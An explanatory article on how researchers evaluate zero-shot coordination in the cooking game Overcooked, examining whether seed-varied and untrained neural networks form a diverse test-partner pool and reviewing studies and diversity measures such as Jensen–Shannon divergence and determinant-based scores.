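# Randomly initialised agents as test partners for coordination: do random seeds give a diverse pool?

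## Testing whether an agent can work with partners it has never met

Zero-shot coordination is the ability of an artificial agent to cooperate with a new partner without further training or prior agreement. Researchers test for it by pairing the agent with partners it did not train with and recording how well the two do together. The easiest way to get such partners is to change the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a computer run, including the starting weights of a neural network. Each new seed gives a new network, with no new code and no human volunteers. But ten partners that differ only in their seeds could behave so similarly that the test has, in effect, only two different partners, or even one.

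### Two cooks and one counter

Suppose two cooks share a small kitchen with a counter in the middle and a corridor one person wide around it. The onions are at one corner and the pots at the opposite corner, so both cooks keep walking round the counter. They can work smoothly if both go clockwise or both go anti-clockwise, but if they go opposite ways, they meet and block each other.

Each cook follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action given what the cook observes. Both cooks receive the same reward for each finished soup. The expected return $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the average total reward per game when the cooks follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. For simplicity, we set it to 1 when the cooks circle the same way and 0 otherwise.

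Self-play trains a policy with a copy of itself as the partner. Nothing in this kitchen favours either direction, so chance events early in training determine which one a run adopts, and both copies then come to depend on it. The result is a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as "an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem". Both conventions score 1 in self-play, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

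Cross-play can. It pairs cooks from separate training runs, and if half the runs settle on each direction, the expected score falls to 1/2. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the same arithmetic for robots that learn to swerve left or right around each other: robots from independent runs crash half the time. With $S$ runs, one can fill an $S \times S$ table of scores and average the diagonal and the rest separately. In slightly simplified notation from Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*,

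$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i, \pi_i), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

A large gap between the two averages shows that the agents do much better with themselves than with each other, but not why. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents by self-play in a simulated kitchen much like the one above. They averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with one another. Clashing directions probably explain part of this gap. But when training games started from a wider range of situations, the cross-play average rose to 198, which suggests that many of the failures came from agents landing in positions they had never seen.

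The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner, $BR(\pi') = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi')$. With a cook who goes clockwise, the best response is to go clockwise too. When the partner could go in either direction, a cook who watches the first few steps and then follows will do nearly as well as the best response to each. A test of zero-shot coordination should reward this skill, but it can do so only if it includes both kinds of partner.

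Training with ten random seeds may or may not produce partners that follow different conventions. If training runs split evenly between clockwise and anticlockwise, the chance that all ten partners go the same way is 1 in 512. But if 95 in 100 runs lead to the clockwise convention, the chance that all ten go clockwise is about 60%, and an agent that can only go clockwise then gets full marks.

### Overcooked

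Most of the evidence on this subject comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a test of coordination. Two players stand on a grid that represents a kitchen. At each time step, a player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the player is facing. To make a soup, the players put three onions from a dispenser in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it from the pot and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

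Papers do not always report scores on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues add up points over 400 time steps. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues count deliveries over 540 steps, and use tomatoes in place of onions.

The original game has five kitchen layouts. In coordination ring, the ingredients, dishes and serving area are at the bottom left and the pots are at the top right. The players can do equally well by both moving clockwise or both moving anti-clockwise. In forced coordination, the players are in separate rooms, one with the ingredients and dishes and the other with the pots and serving area, and they must pass everything over a counter. They don't have to agree on a direction of travel and can't collide, but if one player is idle, the pair makes no soup, however good the other player is. In asymmetric advantages, each player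 can make soup alone, so the pair loses only part of its score if one is idle. What a weak partner can reveal about the agent under test therefore depends heavily on the layout.

### What the test is meant to estimate

The agent whose ability is in question is the ego agent, and the people or agents it will meet in use are its deployment-time partners. For two players, the aim of zero-shot coordination is to find the policy

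$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim D}\left[ J(\pi, \pi') \right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of deployment-time partners. This is the two-player case of the objective in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for running such tests. Their version also covers larger teams, and it assumes that partners come with equal probability from a set of possible ones.

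Nobody has a list of that set. A new partner's conventions, skill and strategy are all unknown at test time, as Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, point out. So the tester assembles an evaluation pool of $M$ partners and reports the average

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} J(\pi, \pi_i).$$

This is a sample mean, so it estimates the expectation above only if the pool resembles a draw from $D$. Suppose 80% of the cooks an agent will meet go clockwise, and the agent can only go clockwise. Its true score is 0.8. A pool of ten clockwise partners gives it 1.0, and so does a pool of a thousand, because adding partners from the same source reduces noise but not bias. A pool split evenly between the directions gives 0.5, which is also a wrong estimate, but it does show that the agent fails with counterclockwise partners.

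Sarkar and colleagues provide some evidence on what $D$ looks like when the partners are people. They had 25 people play on the coordination ring and used a classifier to match moments of play to eight conventions that their training method had produced. Twenty people most often followed the convention that plain self-play had found, three most often followed a second, and two a third. Nobody kept to one convention throughout. The classifier could only choose among those eight, and it placed fewer than half of the observations with more than 50% confidence, so the real mixture is probably messier. Even on these figures, a pool containing only the self-play convention would leave out the convention that five of the 25 people followed most often.

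The right pool of test partners depends on how the problem is defined. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a narrower definition, in which designers agree on a learning algorithm, train their agents separately and then pair them. The partners at deployment are then other runs of the same algorithm, so a set of seeds is close to the correct sample. Treutlein and colleagues contrast this with ad hoc teamwork, which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* and which requires an agent to join unfamiliar teammates of many types.

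The difference shows up in a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers, which look alike, and 0.9 for the tenth. Each self-play run settles on one of the nine, so agents from two runs match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play algorithm trains an agent to do well even if its partner has shuffled the options that look alike, so the agent picks the 0.9 lever. It scores 0.9 with another Other-Play agent and 0 with a self-play agent, so whether it ranks as the best or the worst policy depends on which agents are in the pool.

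When people are the intended partners, the broader objective is the relevant one. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) say that high cross-play between seeds is necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination, though they note that it remains the field's main measure.

### Three things called "random"

The phrase "random agent" can refer to different kinds of partner. The simplest picks each of the six actions with probability 1/6, regardless of the state of the kitchen. It has no weights to vary, so a pool of ten such agents contains only one policy, even if their individual games look different. Gessler and colleagues used such an agent in a small guessing game where one player presses any of several buttons and the lamp that lights up always reveals the answer. Guessers trained by self-play had learned to respond only to the buttons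 their own partner usually pressed, and they failed with new partners. A guesser trained with the uniformly random partner had seen every button and scored perfectly with all partners.

An untrained partner is a neural network with randomly drawn weights that has not been trained. Unlike the uniform agent, it takes the state of the kitchen as input, and its weights determine the probability of each action in that state. Two untrained partners can therefore behave differently, but how much they differ has to be measured. Strouse and colleagues used five such networks as low-skill test partners. Wang and colleagues list untrained partners under "random agents", which makes them easy to confuse with the uniform agent.

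Seed-varied partners start from random weights and are trained by the same method, differing only in seed. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents by self-play, "varying only their random seed", expecting different seeds to lead to different conventions. By the end of training, the agents can cook, and the seed affects only which workable solution each run reaches. The researchers also kept checkpoints, copies saved earlier in training, to represent less skilled players. The first checkpoint of each run is an untrained partner, so untrained and seed-varied partners come from the beginning and end of the same process.

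### What a seed controls

A seed starts a pseudo-random number generator, which the program uses to set the initial weights, to pick an action when the policy gives probabilities to more than one, and to generate any randomness in the environment. The program samples actions this way during training, and also during the test if the tester allows it. The original Overcooked environment has almost no randomness, since players start from fixed positions and objects respond in a fixed way. OvercookedV2, the revised game by Gessler and colleagues, draws a recipe at random for each episode and can also randomise the starting positions.

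For an untrained partner, a new seed changes only the weights and the stream of action choices. Training can amplify these differences, because different early actions lead to different experience, which changes the weight updates and therefore later actions. But if the task has only one good solution, every run may still end there.

Changing only the seed keeps much else fixed, including the learning algorithm, the reward, the size and type of the network, and the weight-initialisation scheme. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this omits important variation. They wrote 22 implementations of Other-Play for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying details such as the network type and initialisation scheme. They trained eight seeds of each and kept the 11 implementations that played well enough. Pairs of agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points, and pairs from different implementations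 averaged 4.85. For this method in this game, varying the seed alone gave about as hard a cross-play test as varying the code. The result may not carry over to ordinary self-play, because Other-Play is designed to suppress arbitrary conventions.

By late 2026, a "seed" no longer had to involve network weights. Chirra and colleagues had language models write and test policies as programs, and counted each fresh session as a seed. On one ring-shaped layout of OvercookedV2, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 152 in self-play and 150 in cross-play, while networks trained by self-play scored 164 and −12. Designers of an ego agent want good cross-play, but in a test pool it is a warning sign, because partners that all work well together may be near-duplicates.

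### Other sources of partners

Random seeds are appealing partly because other sources of test partners have drawbacks. Agents are often built to work with humans, but sessions with human players are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly. Models that imitate humans are cheaper to run. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on about 16 recorded games per layout using behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's next action. They had to add a rule to free the models when they got stuck repeating one action. Scripted agents follow hand-written rules, which get harder to write as the game grows more complex. Teiletche and colleagues used a few scripted agents with deliberately distinct styles as test partners. Agents from other zero-shot coordination algorithms can also be used, but some may resemble the ego agent's own training partners. Wang and colleagues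 prefer to train partners with extra rewards for chosen events in the game, so that each acquires a recognisable habit.

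## Untrained networks as test partners: the experiments and the objection to them

In their review of how researchers test agents in Overcooked, Wang and colleagues list two studies that used untrained networks as partners to stand in for unskilled players: the 2021 study by Strouse and colleagues, and *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues object that random starting weights guarantee neither varied behaviour nor skill, so these partners poorly represent the ones an agent will meet in use.

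### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues wanted to train an agent that could cook with people without data from human games. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn by self-play for a billion steps each. The researchers keep three checkpoints from every run: the network before training, the agent when it earned about half its final reward, and the finished agent. The extra partners require no additional training because the runs already produce these checkpoints.

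In the second stage, a new agent learns by playing with partners drawn at random from these 96 networks. The partners' weights no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to its partners. In about a third of its training games, the partner is an untrained network.

The researchers compared this agent with three others. One learned by self-play. Another came from population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs. The last learned alongside a model that imitated human players. Strouse and colleagues then tested all four with three pools of new partners:

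- a "human proxy", which is a behaviour-cloning model trained on human games that the researchers had set aside;
- 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network architecture and amount of training;
- five untrained networks, intended to test "generalization to low-skill partners".

Each pair played ten 540-step games in each of five kitchens, and the score was the average number of soups delivered. The Fictitious Co-Play agent beat its three rivals with every pool and in every kitchen, and its lead was largest with the untrained partners.

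The pool of 60 combines five seeds, four architectures and three stages of training. The architectures differ in whether they have a memory and in whether their layers are 16 or 256 units wide. The stages are the same as in training, so 20 of the 60 agents are untrained and another 20 are half-trained. Strouse and colleagues nevertheless describe this pool as "diverse yet still skillful". They also took the five untrained networks from it, so two of their three tests share partners. They describe these five as the untrained seeds, but the pool contains 20 untrained networks, five for each architecture, and they do not specify which architecture they chose.

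### The overlap between training and test partners

To find out what made the method work, Strouse and colleagues also trained three variants of it. The first learned with the 32 finished agents but not their earlier checkpoints. The second kept the checkpoints and varied the partners' architectures as well as their seeds. The third varied the architectures but left out the checkpoints. The table gives the average number of soups per game, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

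| Test partners | Full method | Finished partners only | Full method, varied architectures | Finished partners only, varied architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.4 | 9.9 ± 0.6 | 7.0 ± 0.8 |
| Pool of 60 | 11.2 ± 0.1 | 6.9 ± 0.1 | 11.1 ± 0.4 | 8.6 ± 0.4 |
| Untrained | 8.6 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.5 |

When the test partners are untrained networks, leaving the checkpoints out of training cuts the score from 8.6 soups to 1.0. But the agent trained with the full method had already trained with 32 untrained networks. The five in the test had different seeds but came from the same source. If untrained networks all behave in much the same way, that agent had in effect practised for this test, while the variant that scored 1.0 had never trained with such a partner. The result therefore may not show that the full method produces an agent that can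 cope with weak partners in general.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say that their agent's success with these partners "may not be surprising", but they were surprised by how badly the other agents did.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of untrained partners from that of half-trained ones, because leaving out the earlier checkpoints removes both and no variant removes only the untrained ones. Training an agent with half-trained and finished partners would have shown whether experience with moderately weak partners carries over to untrained ones. The closest variant, in the last column of the table, trained only with finished agents of varied architecture. It delivered 3.2 soups with untrained partners, against 1.0 without the varied architectures. This gain must come from generalisation, because the agent never practised with untrained networks. It still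 fell far short of the 8.6 soups that the full method delivered.

The untrained partners also account for much of the difference in the pool of 60. If the five in the separate test are typical of all 20, leaving out the checkpoints lowers the score with untrained partners by 7.6 soups per game. These 20 partners are a third of the pool, so this takes about 2.5 soups off the average for the whole pool. The total difference is 4.3, so untrained partners account for nearly 60% of it. With the other 40 partners, the difference would be about 2.65 soups. The full method would still have a clear advantage, but a smaller one than in the published average.

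All three pools rank the four agents in the same order, so in this comparison the untrained partners changed the size of the gaps but not the ranking. The small standard deviation of 0.2 beside the score of 8.6 means that five training runs of the ego agent gave similar results, but it doesn't measure how much the five untrained partners differed from one another. If those partners were near-copies, the 250 games that each ego agent played with them were in effect games with a single partner.

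Training with checkpoints also helped the agent outside this test, though. With the human proxy, which is not an untrained network, the full agent delivered more than twice as many soups as the variant trained only with finished partners. Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. People delivered significantly more soups with the full agent than with that variant, and they preferred playing with the full agent. So practice with less skilled partners helped the agent work with people, although the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the untrained networks and how much from the half-trained ones.

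One reason may be that weak partners lead the agent into situations it would never reach with a skilled one. This would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that many failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar positions.

The number of seeds mattered less than the checkpoints. With four training runs in the first stage, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, and with 32 it delivered 10.6. Using 64 or 128 runs made little further difference (10.4 and 10.8). The agent trained with four runs and their checkpoints still did much better than the one trained with 32 finished agents, which delivered 4.7.

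An untrained network is useful as a training partner if the agent learns something from it, but as a test partner it should produce a score that predicts how the agent will do with other partners. Strouse and colleagues suggested that agents that failed with untrained networks might also fail with people who are not very skilled. In their human study the agents ranked in the expected order, but the researchers reported averages over all participants, without separate results for the weakest players. Fictitious Co-Play had also done best with all three pools, so the human results do not show that including the untrained pool improved the prediction.

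### MAZE

The headline scores in the Fictitious Co-Play study are averages over five kitchens. They are hard to interpret when the partner is useless, because one player can make soup alone in only some of the kitchens. Xue and colleagues reported results for each kitchen separately.

Their training method, MAZE, is for teams whose members have different abilities, such as a robot arm and a human worker. In self-play, one network has to learn both roles. MAZE instead trains a population of five agents for one role and a population of five partners for the other. Both populations start with random weights. In each generation, the program pairs every agent with a randomly chosen partner and trains the two together, with a bonus for populations whose members choose different actions. The partners for the next generation come from an archive of up to 20 past partners.

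Xue and colleagues compared MAZE with self-play, population play, Fictitious Co-Play, TrajeDi and MEP. TrajeDi and MEP reward differences between the agents in a training population. The researchers tested each method with four kinds of partner: an untrained network to represent people who play badly, a self-play agent for moderate players, a partner trained by MAZE for good players, and a behaviour-cloning model for real people. The table gives the average points per 400-step game with the untrained partner.

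| Training method of the ego agent | Cramped room with split skills | Forced coordination | Asymmetric advantages | Asymmetric advantages, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.8 | 3.3 | 30.6 | 28.0 |
| Population play | 5.0 | 3.0 | 36.0 | 29.8 |
| TrajeDi | 5.5 | 6.0 | 49.3 | 45.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 6.4 | 5.1 | 50.4 | 43.5 |
| MEP | 6.5 | 6.0 | 63.5 | 58.4 |
| MAZE | 7.0 | 7.3 | 74.4 | 56.5 |

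The kitchen affects the score much more than the training method does. Forced coordination requires both players, as does this version of the cramped room, where one player can only carry onions to the pots. The best score in these two kitchens is 7.3. In the two asymmetric kitchens, where either player can do the whole job, the worst score is 28.0, nearly four times as high.

At 20 points per soup, the self-play agent and its untrained partner made one soup in every six games of forced coordination, and the MAZE agent made about one in every three. These soups may be accidents in which the partner happened to put an onion or a dish where the other player could use it. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) counts a game as solved only if the players deliver at least two soups, to distinguish purposeful play from random actions. No method in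 the table averages even half a soup in forced coordination. Differences between scores this low are weak evidence about cooperation, even when they are statistically significant.

In asymmetric advantages, the self-play agent averaged about one and a half soups per game and the MAZE agent nearly four. This large difference probably reflects something useful. The players are in separate rooms, so the untrained partner can't stand in the way and can affect the ego agent only through the pots they share. An ego agent that has learned to leave the onions to its partner will wait for onions that never come, while one that can do the whole job alone keeps delivering soup. The test therefore measures how well an agent manages when its partner does almost nothing. That is worth knowing before pairing the agent with a beginner, but an agent can do well on this test without recognising or following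 anybody's convention.

One could separate cooperation from solo work by running the same test with a partner that never moves. If the ego agent scores just as well, the untrained network has contributed nothing. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the roles reversed in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, putting a random agent in the ego agent's place and pairing it with scripted partners in OvercookedV2. With the most self-sufficient type of partner, the random agent scored between 35 and 40 points in four of the six training kitchens, where agents that had learned from large records of past games scored 40. With the two least self-sufficient types, it scored zero or slightly less in all six. When one player can do the whole job, we may learn almost nothing about the other player from a respectable team score.

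This study also has some overlap between training and test partners, though less than the previous one. Xue and colleagues trained their version of Fictitious Co-Play with five seeds and three checkpoints of each, so five of its 15 training partners were untrained. MAZE's partners also began as random networks, but they improved during training. Yet Fictitious Co-Play did not come first with the untrained partner in any kitchen, so having met such partners in training was evidently not enough to win. The agents also had far less training than those of Strouse and colleagues, at seven million steps each instead of a billion, so some may simply have been less skilled at the game.

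Xue and colleagues also varied how they paired agents with partners during training. In asymmetric advantages, where one player can cook alone, agents scored 48.0 points with an untrained partner if their training pairs were fixed, and 76.0 if each had trained with the partner it worked with worst. In forced coordination, where both players are needed, agents scored 4.0 with either method. Testing only in forced coordination may therefore hide large differences in how agents handle weak partners.

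### The argument against untrained partners

Wang and colleagues make their case against untrained partners in a short passage in an appendix. It combines with a claim in the main text, that a test pool must be diverse to cover the partners an agent will meet, to give the following argument:

1. Drawing a network's weights at random does not ensure that the resulting partners behave diversely.
2. Differences in low-level behaviour are not enough for a diverse test pool. The partners must also perform well.
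3. Untrained networks do not perform well.
4. A pool that lacks diversity cannot represent the partners an agent will meet in use.
5. Untrained partners are therefore a poor stand-in for those partners, and a test with them gives an incomplete picture of an agent's ability to coordinate.

This is an argument, not an experimental result. Wang and colleagues plotted the behaviour of human proxies, self-play agents and their own test partners, and checked how closely rankings based on each matched rankings based on people. They did not include a pool of untrained networks in either comparison.

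Even if random weights do not ensure diversity, untrained partners may still be diverse. There is reason to suspect that untrained networks act alike, since many start out giving every action a similar probability, but only measurement can show how alike they are. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, call random initialisation a simple way to achieve diversity, and warn that the diversity may shrink as training continues. They had training populations in mind rather than test pools, and they did not measure untrained networks either.

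The demand for good performance does not depend on that measurement. Two partners may wander around the kitchen in different ways and still call for the same response, which is to cook alone and keep out of their way. Their differences then don't affect the test. A clockwise cook and an anti-clockwise cook call for opposite responses, but only because both are competent enough to follow a consistent direction. An untrained network doesn't carry onions to the pots by any route, so it can't test whether an agent will follow its partner's route.

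A test pool should include weak partners as well as skilled ones. Wang and colleagues define a diverse set of partners as one that varies in both style and level of skill, and they add weaker checkpoints to their own pool. By that definition, a pool of untrained networks isn't diverse because all of its members are at the bottom of the skill range, and a pool of experts isn't diverse either. The argument therefore rules out using only untrained partners, which neither of the earlier studies did. Strouse and colleagues used them as one of three pools, and Xue and colleagues as one of four kinds of partner.

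The best evidence that untrained partners can't represent the whole range of partners comes from the MAZE experiments. In the asymmetric advantages layout, the MAZE agent scored 74.4 with an untrained partner, while the self-play agent scored 30.6. With a self-play partner, the self-play agent scored 172.6 and the MAZE agent 142.6. The researchers found both differences statistically significant. A tester who had only untrained partners would have picked the MAZE agent, which did worse with the moderately skilled self-play partner. This evidence doesn't depend on whether untrained networks differ from one another.

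Wang and colleagues may also have overrated untrained partners. In a table comparing kinds of test partner, they mark random agents as "unseen", meaning not similar to the training partners. They don't mark self-play agents as unseen, because their own comparison found that a self-play test pool closely resembled the population used for training. But Fictitious Co-Play trains with untrained networks as well as fully trained ones, so neither kind of partner is unseen for that method. Whether a test partner is unseen depends on how the ego agent was trained, which a single mark for each kind of partner can't show.

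### Newer uses of random behaviour

More recent studies tend to use random behaviour only as a baseline. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' benchmark replaces the ego agent with a random agent or one that stands still, to measure how much a team scores without any skill on that side. Their best trained agent often did only slightly better than the random one. For low-skill partners, they used checkpoints that had reached 10% of their final score. These partners play poorly but, unlike untrained networks, have begun to learn the task. Jing and colleagues also use their random agent as a baseline.

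Random actions can also be used to vary a partner's competence. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent that cannot see its partner could still learn how competent that partner is. They trained one agent to prepare onions well, then mixed random actions into its behaviour, from none up to fully random play. The resulting partners range from reliable to erratic, each impaired by a known amount. This is a cleaner way to vary competence than comparing networks from different points in training, which may differ in style as well as skill. But all of the partners come from a single trained agent, so they can't be used to test whether the ego agent copes with different conventions.

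In tasks that one player cannot do alone, a very unskilled partner may be useless even for training. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, adapted Fictitious Co-Play to a game in which two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. If the side-thruster player is inept enough, the craft crashes whatever the other player does, and the agent in training gets no useful signal about which of its actions were good. The researchers therefore changed how they chose the checkpoints, though they still used three levels of skill, from 15 self-play runs.

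Replacing untrained networks with better partners does not remove the overlap between training and testing. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the ego agent trains with 16 self-play agents of varied style and skill, some of them intermediate checkpoints, and is tested with 16 others made by the same procedure. The test partners are new to the ego agent, but both sets lack any kind of behaviour that the procedure never produces.

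## What it means for a pool of partners to be diverse

To check whether a pool repeats itself, a tester must first decide what counts as a difference between two partners. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021), which reviews the measures in use, finds no consistent definition of diversity in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Four kinds of difference matter for test partners. Two partners may act differently in the same situation, cause different events over a whole game, score badly with each other, or need different behaviour from the ego agent. They can differ in one of these ways and match in the others.

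### Different actions in the same state

The simplest way to compare two partners is to put them in the same kitchen state and look at the probabilities they give to the six actions. This comparison uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. A partner that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that picks all six with equal probability has 2.58 bits.

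The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the pool's average policy minus the average entropy of its members. Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, use it as a bonus when training partners. For $N$ partners in a state $s$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(s) = H\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(\pi_n(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

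where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the $N$ policies. The tester then averages this over many states.

At a corner where one cook always turns left and another always turns right, the average policy is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each cook's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1, the highest possible for two partners. If both cooks toss a coin at the corner, the average policy is the same even split, but each cook's own entropy is also 1 and the divergence is 0. Partners that choose at random in the same way therefore score 0, however different their games look. (With natural logarithms, the maximum for two partners is 0.69.)

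A single divergence figure for the whole pool can hide duplicates. If two cooks always turn left and a third always turns right, the pool's divergence is 0.92 bits, even though two of the cooks are identical. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) therefore reports both the divergence of the whole pool and the lowest divergence between any two partners.

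Action divergence also picks up differences that don't matter. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of two teams that divide the cooking in the same way but walk different routes. Their actions often differ, yet the teams could swap players without lowering their scores. The researchers also use a small game called Blind Bandits to show how this can mislead a training method. Two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many conventions lead to one reward, and they all work with one another. Only one convention leads to the other reward, and it doesn't work with any of the rest. Methods that reward action divergence usually fill the pool with variants of the common solution, because there are so many of them.

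Average divergence can also understate how much two agents differ in what they need from a partner. Two cooks might act alike in 99 of 100 equally common states and differ only in the other, where one of them never adds the third onion to the pot. Their average divergence is at most 0.01 bits, but the cook who never adds the third onion needs a partner who finishes every soup.

A result in *CooT*, by Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), shows how hard the numbers are to interpret. They trained an agent on recorded games with one set of partners and tested it with another. To check that the two sets differed, they compared the partners' actions in 10,000 randomly chosen states of coordination ring. The average divergence was 0.331 between the training and test partners, and 0.298 between a random policy and the test partners. They concluded that the training partners were less like the test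 partners than a random policy was.

This is weaker evidence of diversity than it sounds, because a random policy is never very far from any other policy. The divergence between a policy that gives each of six actions a probability of 1/6 and a cook who always takes one particular action is 0.65 bits, whichever action the cook prefers. Two cooks with fixed preferences score 0 in states where they agree and 1 where they disagree, so their average divergence is higher than that if they disagree in more than 65% of states. A competent cook can therefore be closer to a policy that can hardly make soup than to another competent cook. The CooT figures show that the training and test partners weren't near-copies, but not that they needed different teammates.

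### Different events over a game

A tester can ignore individual actions and count what happens in a game. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners*, the first version of the ZSC-Eval paper, each policy gets a list of average event counts. The events include taking an onion or a dish from its dispenser, putting something on a counter, filling a pot, delivering a soup, moving and standing still. With $m$ types of event, policy $i$ has a vector $\theta_i$ of $m$ numbers. The similarity of two policies is the dot product of their vectors, and the diversity of a pool is the determinant of the table of similarities:

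$$K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j, \qquad \mathrm{PD} = \det(K).$$

For two partners, the determinant is $K_{11}K_{22} - K_{12}K_{21}$. Take two vectors of length 1. If they are at a right angle, because the partners have no events in common, then

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1.$$

If they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, then

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.9801 \approx 0.02.$$

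With two partners, the determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that their vectors span. With three, it is the square of a volume, and so on. Three arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper enclose no volume, so three partners described by only two types of event always have a determinant of 0. The determinant is 0 whenever the pool has more partners than there are types of event, however different the partners are.

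It also matters whether the vectors have length 1. The ZSC-Eval formula multiplies raw counts without rescaling them, and one of the paper's results also suggests that the vectors don't have length 1. Wang and colleagues trained 176 candidate partners for coordination ring and searched for the most diverse subsets of 2 to 15. The highest determinant first rose with subset size and then fell. If the vectors had length 1, it could never rise, because each new partner would multiply the determinant by the squared distance between its vector and the space spanned by the others, and that distance would be at most 1. The researchers warn against comparing subsets of different sizes.

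Raw counts let busy partners dominate the diversity score. Suppose we count only the onions and dishes each partner picks up per game. Two busy partners with counts of (30, 2) and (30, 5) are nearly identical in style, with a cosine of 0.995, but their determinant is 8,100. Two idle partners with counts of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have nothing in common, but their determinant is 0.0001. If the tester uses raw counts, partners that do almost nothing score near 0 however different they are.

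ZSC-Eval's list of events complicates this, because it includes moving and standing still. An idle partner can record hundreds of these events in a 400-step game. If one partner stands still 300 times and moves 50 times, and another does the reverse, their determinant is more than seven billion, even if neither ever picks up an onion. A raw determinant therefore depends heavily on which events the tester lists and how often they occur.

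Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the effect of activity, but it would give the two idle partners above the maximum score of 1 for a difference of one stray pickup in ten games. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) normalises the event vectors before choosing 12 of 60 candidates for each Overcooked layout, but otherwise follows ZSC-Eval's selection method.

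Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) proposed the determinant measure in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by its actions in a sample of states. In their main experiments, they measure similarity with a squared-exponential function, which is 1 for identical policies and falls towards 0 as the policies' actions differ more. With that function, busy partners gain no advantage from having longer vectors, and a large pool of distinct partners never scores exactly 0. ZSC-Eval kept the determinant but changed the policy description and the similarity function.

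Even with suitable scaling, event counts can fail to capture the most important convention in a ring-shaped kitchen, which is the direction the cooks walk. A clockwise cook and an anti-clockwise cook block each other, but they can pick up the same number of onions, fill the same number of pots and take the same number of steps. Their vectors are then identical and the determinant is 0. The determinant is also 0 for two cooks who do the same jobs in the same proportions at different speeds, so it doesn't measure that kind of difference in skill.

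### Different scores together

Cross-play detects clashing directions that event counts can miss. For a test pool, the scores of individual pairings are more useful than the averages because they show which partners form compatible groups.

Loo and colleagues define such groups by saying that two partners share a play style if

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) \approx J(\pi_1, \pi_1) \approx J(\pi_2, \pi_2).$$

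Two partners with the same style do about as well together as each does with a copy of itself. The researchers drew heat maps of the scores among 16 partners in each of the five original kitchens. They counted five styles in forced coordination and six in counter circuit, a larger ring-shaped kitchen. The groups were less distinct in coordination ring and in the cramped room, perhaps because those kitchens are simpler.

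This definition doesn't separate style from skill. An expert and its own half-trained checkpoint have different self-play scores, so they count as having different styles even if both always walk clockwise. Two untrained partners that score 0 in every pairing count as having the same style, even if one stands in a corner and the other blocks the corridor.

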